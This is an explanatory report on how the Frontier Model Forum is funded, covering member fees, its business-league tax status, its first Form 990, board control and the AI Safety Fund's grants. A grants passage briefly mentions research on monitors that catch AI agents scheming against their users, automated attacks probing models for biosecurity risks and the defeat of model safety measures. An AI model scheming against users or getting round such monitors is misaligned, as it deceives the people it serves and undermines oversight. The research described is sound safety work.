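# How the Frontier Model Forum is funded: member commitments and tax filings

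## Who pays for the Forum and what members commit to

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit through which large artificial intelligence companies work together on the safety and security of their most capable models, called frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members as of the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, dated December 2025, and no other company is known to have joined since.

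The Forum has three mandates in frontier AI safety and security: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It focuses on severe risks to the public, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum is funded by fees from its member firms, according to the only sentence about money on its *Our mission* page in September 2026. Its first tax return supports this, listing all but about $1,100 of that year's income as "membership dues". The companies that build the models therefore pay for the body that writes guidance on building them safely, but how much each company pays is not public.

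### What the tax status means

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, which means it falls under the section of the US tax code that exempts groups such as business leagues and chambers of commerce from income tax. The IRS, the federal tax agency, defines a business league as an association of persons that exists to promote their common business interest. Its activities must aim to improve business conditions for a whole line of business, generally an industry, and none of its net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual.

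Donors can deduct gifts to charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), as charitable contributions. Payments to a business league don't qualify for that deduction, but under the IRS's *Tax treatment of donations* a company may deduct them as a business expense if they are ordinary and necessary in the conduct of its trade. A business league may also lobby freely on matters related to its purpose, whereas a charity risks its exemption if it lobbies too much.

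Members cannot deduct any share of their fees that goes to lobbying. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) give the example of an association that collects $100,000 in dues and notifies its members that 25% is non-deductible, so they cannot deduct $25,000 of the total. An association can instead pay a "proxy tax" on its lobbying spending, which lets it skip the notices and lets its members deduct their full dues.

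The Forum states that it does not lobby. Its tax return for fiscal year 2024 (July 2023 to June 2024), which the non-profit data site Siviq reproduces line by line, is consistent with that statement. The Forum claimed an exception for organisations whose only lobbying is in-house and costs $2,000 or less. The claim implies that the Forum spent at most $2,000 on lobbying, but not that it spent nothing. It also implies that the lobbying rule did not reduce the members' tax deductions that year.

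This evidence has two limits. The tax definition of lobbying covers attempts to influence legislation and direct approaches to the President, cabinet members and other very senior officials, so technical talks with agency staff will often fall outside it. The Forum's return also would not include what member firms spend on their own lobbyists.

Outsiders learn about the Forum's finances mainly from that return, Form 990. An exempt organisation must file the full form each year if it takes in $200,000 or more, or holds assets of $500,000 or more at the end of the year. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the filer reports its activities, finances, governance and the pay of certain people, and both the filer and the IRS must make the completed form available to the public, except for certain information about contributors.

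That exception is wide for business leagues. Since May 2020, they may report the amount each substantial contributor gave without naming the contributor, even to the IRS, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They need only keep the names in their own records in case of an examination. Charities must still give the IRS the names, though the public generally does not see them.

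On its first return, the Forum indicated that it did not have to file the schedule of contributors, probably because it booked its fees as revenue from services and reported no contributions. The public can therefore see the total but no breakdown by firm, not even an anonymous one.

### The membership criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, sets out three criteria that a company must meet to join. They concern the company's capability, safety record and willingness to contribute.

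An applicant to the Forum must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A company that trails the leader by less than a year can therefore still qualify. The Forum chose this threshold to include more firms than the few at the very front.

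The original membership rule was stricter. The founding announcement, as reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, defined frontier models as those that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models then in existence. It also required members to both develop and deploy such models, while the later text requires only one or the other. Neither version provides for reassessing members that later fall behind.

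**Safety record.** The applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Because these requirements concern documents and processes, a company could meet them all without ever having delayed a model.

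**Intention to contribute.** The applicant must promise to take part in the Forum's activities, including its workshops, and to help fund its "safety efforts" for "a minimum of three years". This is the only published term covering members' payments. The annual report shortens the condition to "clear intentions to contribute" and omits the three years, so the June 2025 wording is the most recent full statement.

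### What the three-year condition leaves open

The condition doesn't specify an amount. The Forum has not published a fee scale or formula, and it has not disclosed whether a company the size of Microsoft pays the same as Anthropic. The condition is also vague about what the money funds. "Safety efforts" most naturally means the Forum's own budget, but a member could read it to include related projects.

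The page also doesn't mention a penalty for leaving early. Any such penalty would be in the Forum's bylaws or its agreements with members. In its Form 990 response on public access to its governing documents, the Forum said it had spent its first year developing them, had added material on membership and governance to its website, and planned to do more. The website material does not cover withdrawal, so it is unknown whether the three-year commitment is an enforceable debt or a statement of good faith.

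It is also unclear whether the condition binds the four founding members, who set up the Forum rather than applying to join it. In its tax return, the Forum listed writing membership criteria and an application process among its achievements for fiscal year 2024, which began in the month it was founded. The criteria were therefore probably written after the founders became members. The founders may have accepted the same terms when the Forum adopted them, since it would be odd to ask more of newcomers than of themselves, but no public document confirms that they accepted them.

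The table shows the dates that follow if the condition applies to every member and the period starts when a firm joins. It also lists each firm's director as of December 2025.

| Member firm | Joined | Three years end | Director and post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | July 2026 | Michael Sellitto, Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | July 2023 | July 2026 | Owen Larter, Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
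| Microsoft | July 2023 | July 2026 | Natasha Crampton, Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | July 2026 | Sasha Baker, Head of National Security Policy |
| Amazon | May 2024 | May 2027 | Nicole Foster, Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Meta | May 2024 | May 2027 | Polina Zvyagina, Director, AI Policy and Governance |

Other starting points would move these dates somewhat. If founders' commitments began with the adoption of the criteria, they could last as late as June 2027. If members pay by fiscal year, and Amazon and Meta first paid for the year that began in July 2024, their three years also end in June 2027.

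On the simplest reading, the founders have been free to leave since the summer of 2026. No news of a departure or a renewal has appeared. The September 2026 version of the Frontier Model Forum's page still lists member fees as the source of funds, so the arrangement continued past the founders' first three years, but the page does not name the firms that were paying. Most likely, all four founders renewed without announcing it. A withdrawal by one of the best-known companies in the industry would have been hard to hide, if only because its director would have had to leave too.

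### How payment and control go together

In its first tax return, the Forum reported that it has one class of voting members and that each voting member may appoint one director to its board. It also reported that no board decisions need the members' approval. On paper, the firms control the Forum through the directors they appoint and have no separate veto.

The six directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report fit the rule of one director per firm. Four hold posts in policy or public affairs, and none comes from a university, a government or a civil society group. If the firms pay different amounts, those that pay more get no extra seats, since the rule gives each voting member one.

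The board was smaller in fiscal year 2024. The return lists the executive director, Chris Meserole, along with Sellitto, Crampton, Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Nicklas Lundblad of Google DeepMind, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who served until October 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined some weeks before the year ended, but the return lists no director from either. The Forum did not pay the firms' directors, who by its own report worked an average of one hour a week.

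The Forum's return counted four of its five voting directors as "independent" in Form 990's technical sense, and the count would be very different in the everyday sense. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) explains that, among other tests, an independent director must not have been paid as an officer or employee of the filing organisation or a related one, or have received more than $10,000 from them as a contractor. A salary from a member firm does not count against a director. The four "independent" directors were almost certainly the founding members' four appointees, and the fifth was Meserole, the only one whose salary came from the Forum.

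The Forum's conflict-of-interest policy requires each director to sign a yearly statement, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties that could cause a conflict. Such a policy can help identify a director who owns shares in one of the Forum's suppliers. It is less suited to a conflict between the Forum's mission and the interests of a director's employer, because the appointment rule creates that conflict for every board seat.

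### Can the Forum be independent of its members?

Critics objected to the arrangement from the start. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called the new body "a self-regulatory AI industry club" and remarked sarcastically that self-regulation always goes so well. Three years later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised the idea that the labs could police themselves. Gates and Clegg were talking about the industry in general, and the article does not report that either had examined the Forum's finances.

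Applied to the Forum, the objection is roughly that the member firms supply almost all of its income and appoint its directors, while its staff write guidance on matters where strict advice would cost those firms money, such as when a model is too dangerous to release. Staff who know this may avoid conclusions their funders would reject without being told to. The guidance could then be milder than an outsider would have made it, even if everyone acted in good faith.

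The Forum's legal form adds some weight to this, because a business league must promote its industry's common interest to keep its tax exemption. Safer models and public trust may well serve that interest. But where safety and the industry's interest conflict, the Forum's tax status gives it no reason to favor safety.

In its public reply, the Forum says that its work benefits the public and that it does not lobby. It also says that its closeness to the firms makes it useful, because it can draw on their technical and operational expertise. The point about closeness is the stronger one. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Companies guard such information closely, and an outside watchdog would have had trouble getting competitors to hand it over. The Forum also tends to be frank about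 whose views its publications contain. For instance, it presents its May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds as a record of "emerging industry consensus".

The Forum openly describes itself as "industry-supported," which would answer a charge of deception, but critics are not quite accusing it of that. Regulators can use its work as a record of what six companies agree on, but that record cannot also serve as an outside check on those companies.

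In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum promised on its *Our mission* page that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 the Forum had removed the promise from the page, and its annual report lists no such board. Over the same two years, the wording of its research mandate changed from advancing "independent research and science" to advancing "the science", which may be only an editing change. The missing advisory board is harder to dismiss, because it was the only part of the published design that would have given people outside the member firms a standing role, even without a vote.

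The funding terms could give the Forum's staff some protection from pressure by members. If a member really must pay for three years, it cannot cut off the money the month after a report it dislikes. That protection would be strongest early in a commitment and weaken over time. On the simplest reading, it ended for the founders in July 2026, unless they have agreed to a further term that the Forum has not announced.

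## What the tax return and annual report show

The Forum spent about half of its income in its first year. It reported income of $2,001,096 and spending of $1,026,420 for July 2023 to June 2024, leaving a surplus of $974,676. These figures come from its first Form 990. The Forum filed the form in February 2025 under the tax number 93-3755892, and Siviq reproduces it from IRS data. The December 2025 annual report adds one page of finances, with rounded figures for the Forum's first two years.

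The Forum calls July 2023 to June 2024 "FY 2023" in its tax return, which matches the IRS's label for the tax year, but FY2024 in its annual report. A reader comparing the two could easily count the same $2 million twice. The return's mention of hiring in "March of FY 2023" means March 2024.

### Income and spending

Membership dues made up $2,000,000 of the income. The rest was $1,094 in miscellaneous revenue and $2 in investment income. The Forum reported no contributions, so it had no contributors to list, and the return does not identify any payers.

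The table groups the year's costs.

| Cost | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $401,888 | 39% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
| Advertising | $165,105 | 16% |
| Other outside services | $77,864 | 8% |
| Travel | $73,882 | 7% |
| Office space | $35,109 | 3% |
| Information technology | $24,634 | 2% |
| Accounting fees | $16,660 | 2% |
| Everything else | $29,000 | 3% |
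| Total | $1,026,420 | 100% |

The Forum spent little on pay because it had hardly any staff. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, started in October 2023, and the next employee arrived in March 2024. Salaries for everyone other than Meserole came to $80,833, less than half of what the Forum spent on advertising.

The legal fees make sense because four competitors were setting up a joint body and had to agree on its governing documents. The advertising expense is harder to explain, since the Forum sells nothing and the return doesn't describe what was advertised. It could have paid for job notices, branding or promotion of the Forum's publications.

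The Forum paid no grants that year, so the AI Safety Fund's grants did not come out of its accounts.

### The executive director's pay

The return gives two different figures for Meserole's pay. Part VII, the list of directors and officers, gives $88,172. Part IX, the statement of expenses, gives $288,172 for all officers, directors and key employees, and Meserole was the only one of them the Forum paid.

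Both figures can be right. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, an organisation with a fiscal year must use the calendar year for the pay it reports in Part VII, but its fiscal year for Part IX. The calendar year that ended within the Forum's first fiscal year was 2023. Meserole started in October, so the smaller figure would cover less than three months of work and the larger one about nine.

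Two other entries make it unlikely that the gap of exactly $200,000 between the figures comes from a dropped digit. The Forum reported only one employee on its payroll filings, which is correct for calendar 2023 but wrong for the full fiscal year. It also reported $28,272 in payroll taxes. That is 7.7% of total wages if Meserole earned $288,172 in the fiscal year, close to the 7.65% that US employers pay on most wages, but it would be nearly 17% if he earned $88,172.

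On this reading, Meserole earned $200,000 in the first half of 2024, or $400,000 a year if the sum included no bonus. At that rate, $88,172 is about 80 days' pay, which would put his start in mid-October. The Forum reported that independent people set the salary using data on comparable jobs, and that the board documented the process.

Siviq's comparison is misleading because it uses the smaller pay figure. It puts the Forum's top pay at 4.4% of revenue and ranks it at the 32nd percentile among similar non-profits, but the fiscal-year figure is 14.4%.

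The Forum reported no contractor who received more than $100,000, despite its $202,278 legal bill. The calendar-year rule may also explain this, since the contractor count covers calendar 2023 and the lawyers may have earned most of their fees in 2024. The Forum may instead have divided the work among several firms. The return does not list the lawyers it used.

### Where the surplus was

Much of the $974,676 surplus was not cash. At the end of June 2024, the Forum had $403,356 in its bank accounts and was owed $500,000. It also held $98,517 in intangible assets and $3,281 in other assets, and it owed $30,478 in unpaid bills and accrued costs.

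The Forum uses accrual accounting, which means it records income when it earns it, even if the money arrives later. The $500,000 was almost certainly membership fees, because the Forum had practically no other income. The fees also appear to be for the year just ended. If the Forum had billed members early for the following year, it should have recorded a matching liability for services it had yet to provide, but it recorded none. Members had therefore paid about $1.5 million of the $2 million by the end of June.

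At the year's average rate of spending, the cash in hand would have lasted just under five months. With the missing $500,000, it would have lasted more than twice as long. So although the surplus equalled nearly half the year's income, it was a modest reserve for an organisation that had just begun to hire.

The intangible assets probably began as a single purchase. Adding the year's $11,483 in depreciation back to their reported value gives exactly $110,000, a plausible price for a website or software, though the return does not identify the asset. The Forum is spreading the cost over several years, so most of it does not appear in the year's spending.

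The balance sheet does not include the fees that the founding members had promised for later years. Dues for a future year become income only when that year arrives, so the absence of these fees is not evidence either way on whether the three-year commitment is legally binding.

### No audit

No independent accountant audited, reviewed or compiled the Forum's financial statements for its first year. Wegner CPAs of Alexandria, Virginia, prepared the tax return, but a preparer does not test the client's books as an auditor would. The Forum sent the return to its directors and gave them a chance to correct it.

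Another page of the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains that the agency does not require an audit with Form 990, so the Forum broke no rule by filing without one. The public figures therefore rest on the Forum's own bookkeeping, and the annual report mentions no audit for the second year either. The Forum also answered that it had no written policy on whistleblowers or on keeping documents, though it did keep minutes of board meetings. This is unremarkable for a new body with a handful of staff.

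### The lobbying answer

Business leagues that collect dues complete part of Schedule C, the form for political and lobbying activity, to show whether the rules on lobbying notices apply to them. The Forum's return includes this schedule, but that isn't a sign that the Forum lobbied. In the data on Siviq, the field "SubjectToProxyTaxInd" has the value 1, meaning yes. This records the answer that requires a dues-collecting organisation to complete Schedule C, and does not show that the Forum owed the proxy tax on lobbying.

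The Forum claimed the $2,000 exception on the schedule. Under the IRS instructions, an organisation qualifies only if it spent no more than $2,000 on direct lobbying by its own people, excluding overhead such as a share of the rent. It must also have had no political spending, no foreign lobbying and no other lobbying costs, including payments to outside lobbyists. If the Forum answered correctly, none of its legal fees paid for lobbying by a law firm, and none of its advertising urged the public to support or oppose legislation.

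This part of the schedule has no separate answer for an organisation that spent nothing, so the Forum would have claimed the same exception if it had done no lobbying. In September 2026 it still stated on its website that it does not lobby. The only available return ends in June 2024, so the claim can't yet be checked against a public filing for the period since then.

### What the annual report adds

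The Frontier Model Forum's annual report puts operating revenue at $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025. The 2024 figure matches the dues in the tax return. The 2025 figure is the only public figure for the Forum's income after June 2024.

The annual report also divides each year's spending into programs, administration and development. The tax return lacks this breakdown because business leagues may leave those columns blank. The shares below are listed under the years they appear to belong to, and the dollar amounts are the fiscal year 2024 shares multiplied by the total spending in the return.

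| Category | Fiscal year 2024 | In dollars | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 55% | about $565,000 | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | about $431,000 | 35% |
| Development | 3% | about $31,000 | 4% |

The shares are probably matched to the right years. Administration plausibly took more of the budget in the first year, when the Forum had to pay to set itself up. If all the legal fees counted as administration, they would make up almost half of it.

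In the tax return, the Forum used "development" to mean its work on admitting new members, not developing AI. It described its programs as publishing best practices and issue briefs and running working groups with member firms. It described its administration as hiring and setting up internal processes.

In fiscal year 2025 the program work included briefs on biological safety tests and on using AI for cyber defence, as well as a side event at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. The annual report does not give separate costs for these activities.

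The annual report does not give total spending, so the fiscal year 2025 spending shares cannot be converted into dollars. If the Forum had spent all of that year's income, programs would have cost $1.83 million and administration $1.05 million. But it spent only about half its income the year before and had reserves to draw on, so the total could be well below $3 million or somewhat above it.

### An estimate of the fee

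The Forum has not published its fee, but the totals suggest $500,000 a year per member. That is $2 million split among the four founding members, or $3 million split among six after Amazon and Meta joined. If every firm pays that amount, each three-year commitment would be worth $1.5 million. No member has confirmed this estimate.

The balance sheet gives it some support. The $500,000 still outstanding in June 2024 equals one firm's share, which is what would remain if three of the four founders had paid. The return also lists directors only from the founding members, although Amazon and Meta had joined in May. That would make sense if they took their board seats and began paying in the fiscal year that started in July.

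But unequal fees could produce the same totals. If Google and Microsoft were each charged $750,000, and the much smaller Anthropic and OpenAI $250,000 each, the founders' fees would still total $2 million, and the outstanding $500,000 could be the two smaller firms' fees. Amazon and Meta may also have paid part of a year's fee in fiscal year 2024. If each owed $250,000 for that period, the founders' average fee would have been only $375,000, and it would have had to rise the following year for all six to pay the same.

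Equal fees are still the most likely arrangement, because they don't require the rate to have changed between the two years and are consistent with each member appointing one director. The average fee for fiscal year 2025 is more certain than the fee for any particular company, because it assumes only that the six members paid the $3 million.

### The missing second return

The Forum's return for fiscal year 2025 was due by May 2026, assuming the usual extension. No public copy has turned up, and in June 2026 Siviq still showed the fiscal year 2024 return as the latest. The Forum may still have filed on time, since data sites can take time to add new filings. The Forum reported that it provides its return on request. No annual report for the year to June 2026 has appeared either.

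The second return should contain the total spending that the annual report leaves out and Meserole's pay for all of calendar 2024. It would also show how much members owed a year later.

### How small the fee is for a member

Even at $500,000 a year, membership would cost the largest firms very little. Microsoft reported revenue of about $245 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2024, which means it took in $500,000 in a little over a minute on average.

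The fee is a poor guide to how much a company spends on safety, since member firms pay their own safety researchers, testers and security staff directly. The Forum's accounts also leave out the value of any unpaid time members' employees give to its working groups, because the IRS tells organisations not to report volunteer time as revenue.

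## The AI Safety Fund and its separate money

The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to study the safety of frontier models. The Forum's founding members and four philanthropic donors announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, at least five times what the Forum earned in fees that fiscal year. The two sums should not be added together, because the fees are yearly income that pays for the Forum's staff, lawyers and offices, while the fund is a single sum meant to cover several years of grants.

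The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy founded in Colorado in 1997, ran the fund until mid-2025, when the Forum took it over. This is why the Forum reported no grants for fiscal year 2024, although the fund's first round began in April 2024.

### Who paid in

The four donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In their joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies called the money "initial funding" and said they expected more from other partners. According to a footnote, Packard had not yet formally committed its share, so the first total may have included a gift that was only planned. Later donor lists replace Schmidt with Schmidt Sciences, his philanthropic organisation.

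Amazon and Meta are not on any of the lists. This suggests that a company can join the Forum without paying into the fund, even though the membership criteria include helping with "safety efforts".

The supporters have not published how they split the cost, and only McGovern's contribution has surfaced. Granted AI's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a page on a site that compiles foundation grants, lists $1 million to the Meridian Institute in 2023 in support of the fund. If the other three donors gave the same amount, the companies would have put in between $6 million and $8 million, or $1.5 million to $2 million each. These figures are only illustrative, since one large gift from Schmidt or Tallinn would change them a good deal.

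Other records could narrow the range. Private foundations must list their grants in their annual tax returns, so Packard's should include its gift. Meridian's returns should show what it paid to the first recipients. The companies' shares will be harder to find because the public copies generally omit contributors' names.

The companies also had their own reason to pay, because earlier in 2023 they had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. In OpenAI's post, they described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

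### The two rounds of grants

Meridian chose the first recipients by invitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money went to "solicited grantees" working on new ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of frontier models. The fund would support research only on deployed versions of those models.

The second round was open to applicants. Meridian issued its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), in November 2024 and closed it in January 2025. It planned grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, and hoped to fund eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity. Further calls covered synthetic content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

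| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Began | April 2024 | November 2024 |
| Selection | By invitation | From over 100 proposals |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| In charge at the time of award | Meridian Institute | The Forum |

The second-round applicants waited about ten months for an answer. The Forum made the awards in November 2025 and named the recipients on 11 December in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

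Several of the projects concern agents. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto are studying how to keep groups of agents under control.

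In biology, the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins that mimic known threats, Faculty AI on automated attacks that probe models for biosecurity risks, and FutureHouse on benchmarks for AI-designed experiments. Cybersecurity projects at Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights compare people working with and without AI. The last grant went to FAR.AI for a study of the gap between models' safety measures and the people trying to defeat them. None of the eleven titles mentions synthetic content, although it was a requested topic in one of the calls.

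If the one-year limit held, these projects should be finishing around the end of 2026.

### What the grants produced

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. SecureBio wrote it to measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, a skill that is harder to learn from a textbook than theory is. Many of the questions depend on what a scientist would see in the laboratory, so the test includes original photographs and microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it.

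Nemesys Insights produced a companion set for bacteria, with about 1,000 prompts that follow the steps an attacker would have to take. As of the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, the set had not been released, pending a review of whether the prompts themselves could be dangerous. Both groups also won second-round grants.

A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model would be much use to a beginner in a laboratory. The Forum helped pay for a trial of that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic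 sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

Only 4 of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. In the group with the models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected far more people to finish, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It tested models from mid-2025.

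### Reconciling the totals

The Forum gives two figures for the fund's size. The annual report gives $12 million, while the grant announcement of the same month gives "over $10 million". As of August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page also gives the lower figure, in slightly different words. Both can be true, and the higher figure may include later gifts or interest, but the Forum has not explained it.

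Spending across the two rounds comes to about $9.2 million, but the director's letter in the annual report says the Forum "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. That leaves roughly $800,000 unexplained.

The biology grants that the Forum described in June 2025 don't fill the gap. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum credited the virology and bacterial benchmarks to its work with the fund. These benchmarks were finished by early 2025, months before the second round, so their cost is almost certainly part of the first $4 million.

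The Forum's share of the laboratory trial's cost could have been several hundred thousand dollars. Paying 153 people for about 37 four-hour sessions each would have cost around $450,000 at an assumed $20 an hour, before any rent, equipment or staff. But the Forum's money may not have gone through the fund. The June post describes the trial as funded by the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the annual report distinguishes the Forum's support for the fund from its "direct funding to grantees". Hong and colleagues thank the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation for grants but don't mention the fund.

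Going by that wording, the Forum paid for the trial from its own budget, and the director either counted it loosely or included something else, such as Meridian's running costs. The only hint that the fund paid instead is that the June post gives the fund's email address for questions. The post gives no amounts, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

A rough estimate of the money left over is $1 million to $2 million, enough for two to four grants of the second round's average size. Subtracting both rounds from $12 million leaves $2.8 million, before any charge for running the fund. If Meridian kept 10% of the total, which is an assumption, $1.6 million would remain. If the fund did allocate more than $10 million, less than $2 million would remain. Some money was still left in August 2026, when the Forum was describing plans for the "remaining funds".

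### The move to direct management

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a financial crisis, a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for US non-profits, and planned to transfer some of its projects to other organisations. It expected to finish by the end of September, but its *Privacy Policy* later gave 31 August as the date by which it would be fully closed.

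The Forum then took over the AI Safety Fund. According to a notice on the fund's old website, which survives in an unofficial copy, the Forum would bring "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could align research spending with new safety priorities.

The original design had tried to limit that closeness. The companies had an outside administrator, Meridian, manage the money, and its 2024 call for proposals said that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal. The separation was never complete, because the advisory committee included experts from AI companies, but Meridian did not answer to a board that the companies had appointed.

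The Forum now awards the AI Safety Fund's grants, and the companies whose models the grantees test control the Forum. Amazon and Meta each have a director on its board, though neither is listed as a supporter of the fund, while the four philanthropic donors have none. The directors may never look at an individual proposal, but the Forum has not published a rule that would stop them.

Some safeguards date from when Meridian administered the fund. Applicants in the second round had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and reviewers were to judge proposals on published criteria, including impact, feasibility and the team's qualifications. Grantees were expected to make their results openly available unless release could cause harm. In its December 2025 announcement, the Forum mentioned only "a rigorous review process". Neither the announcement nor the fund's current page names the reviewers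 or repeats the promise about critics. The earlier description of the fund as independently administered has also been removed, which is accurate, but nothing has replaced it.

It is also unclear who picked the second-round winners. Meridian had the proposals for almost four months before it announced its closure, and may have ranked them or even chosen the recipients. If so, the Forum's first real decisions will be about the remaining money. The list of winners gives little cause for suspicion, since Apollo Research and FAR.AI both look for failures that could embarrass the member firms, but they applied under the old terms.

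The laboratory trial is the better documented case of the Forum as a funder. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and they registered their main measure of success before the work began. The trial was less independent at the publication stage, because a ten-person advisory board that included the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, had to authorise the paper. Meserole could not have blocked it alone unless the board required unanimity. A review of this kind makes sense for research that could help someone build a weapon, but it would be more convincing if no funder took part.

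### How the transfer should appear in the tax returns

The Forum's later tax returns could make its income appear to have suddenly multiplied, even though its own budget had not grown. The fund had up to $8 million left after the first round. If the Forum received all of it and reported it as a contribution, that money plus $3 million in fees would bring the Forum's income for the year to $11 million.

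If the transfer arrived by 30 June 2025, it belongs in the fiscal year 2025 return. If it arrived later, it belongs in the next return, which is due by May 2027 with the usual extension. The later date is more likely because Meridian was still winding down that summer, and the $3 million of revenue in the annual report is too small to include a gift of several million dollars, unless the Forum excluded it from "operating revenue". Either way, the $5.2 million in grants should fall in the year from July 2025 to June 2026. If the transfer came in the fiscal year before the grants, the Forum would show a large surplus and then a large loss, neither of which would be a good guide to its finances.

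Alternatively, if Meridian had already chosen the recipients and the Forum merely passed the money on, the Forum could treat itself as a custodian. It would then record the cash on its balance sheet with a matching liability, and might report none of it as income or grants.

If the Forum reports the grants as its own, its Form 990 should give more detail than the announcement. One schedule lists each US organisation that received more than $5,000 and the amount, and another covers grants abroad. The return would also show any balance that donors have restricted to a particular purpose. Meridian probably attached such a restriction, because a charity can't normally give its assets to a business league for general use. The Forum would then have to spend the leftover money on research, not on its own running costs.

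### Size and activity since 2025

The fund is small compared with the demand for it, and smaller still compared with the revenues of the companies behind it. If the hundred or more applicants had each asked for $350,000, the low end of the range in the cybersecurity call, their requests would have totaled at least $35 million, nearly seven times what the second round paid out.

At the launch, the companies said this was a first instalment. Three years later, the same eight supporters are listed and no new contribution has been announced. The total may have grown from just over $10 million to $12 million, which would be a modest increase for a period when the industry's spending on AI soared. The companies also pay for safety research in-house, but that does not replace work by people who don't depend on them for a salary.

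There are no known grants from 2026. In August, the latest item on the fund's page was still the December 2025 announcement. The Forum intended to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and it has not announced another open call. With so little left, choosing a few specific problems and inviting people to solve them may be sensible, but it would also give the Forum more say over what researchers study than Meridian's open calls did.
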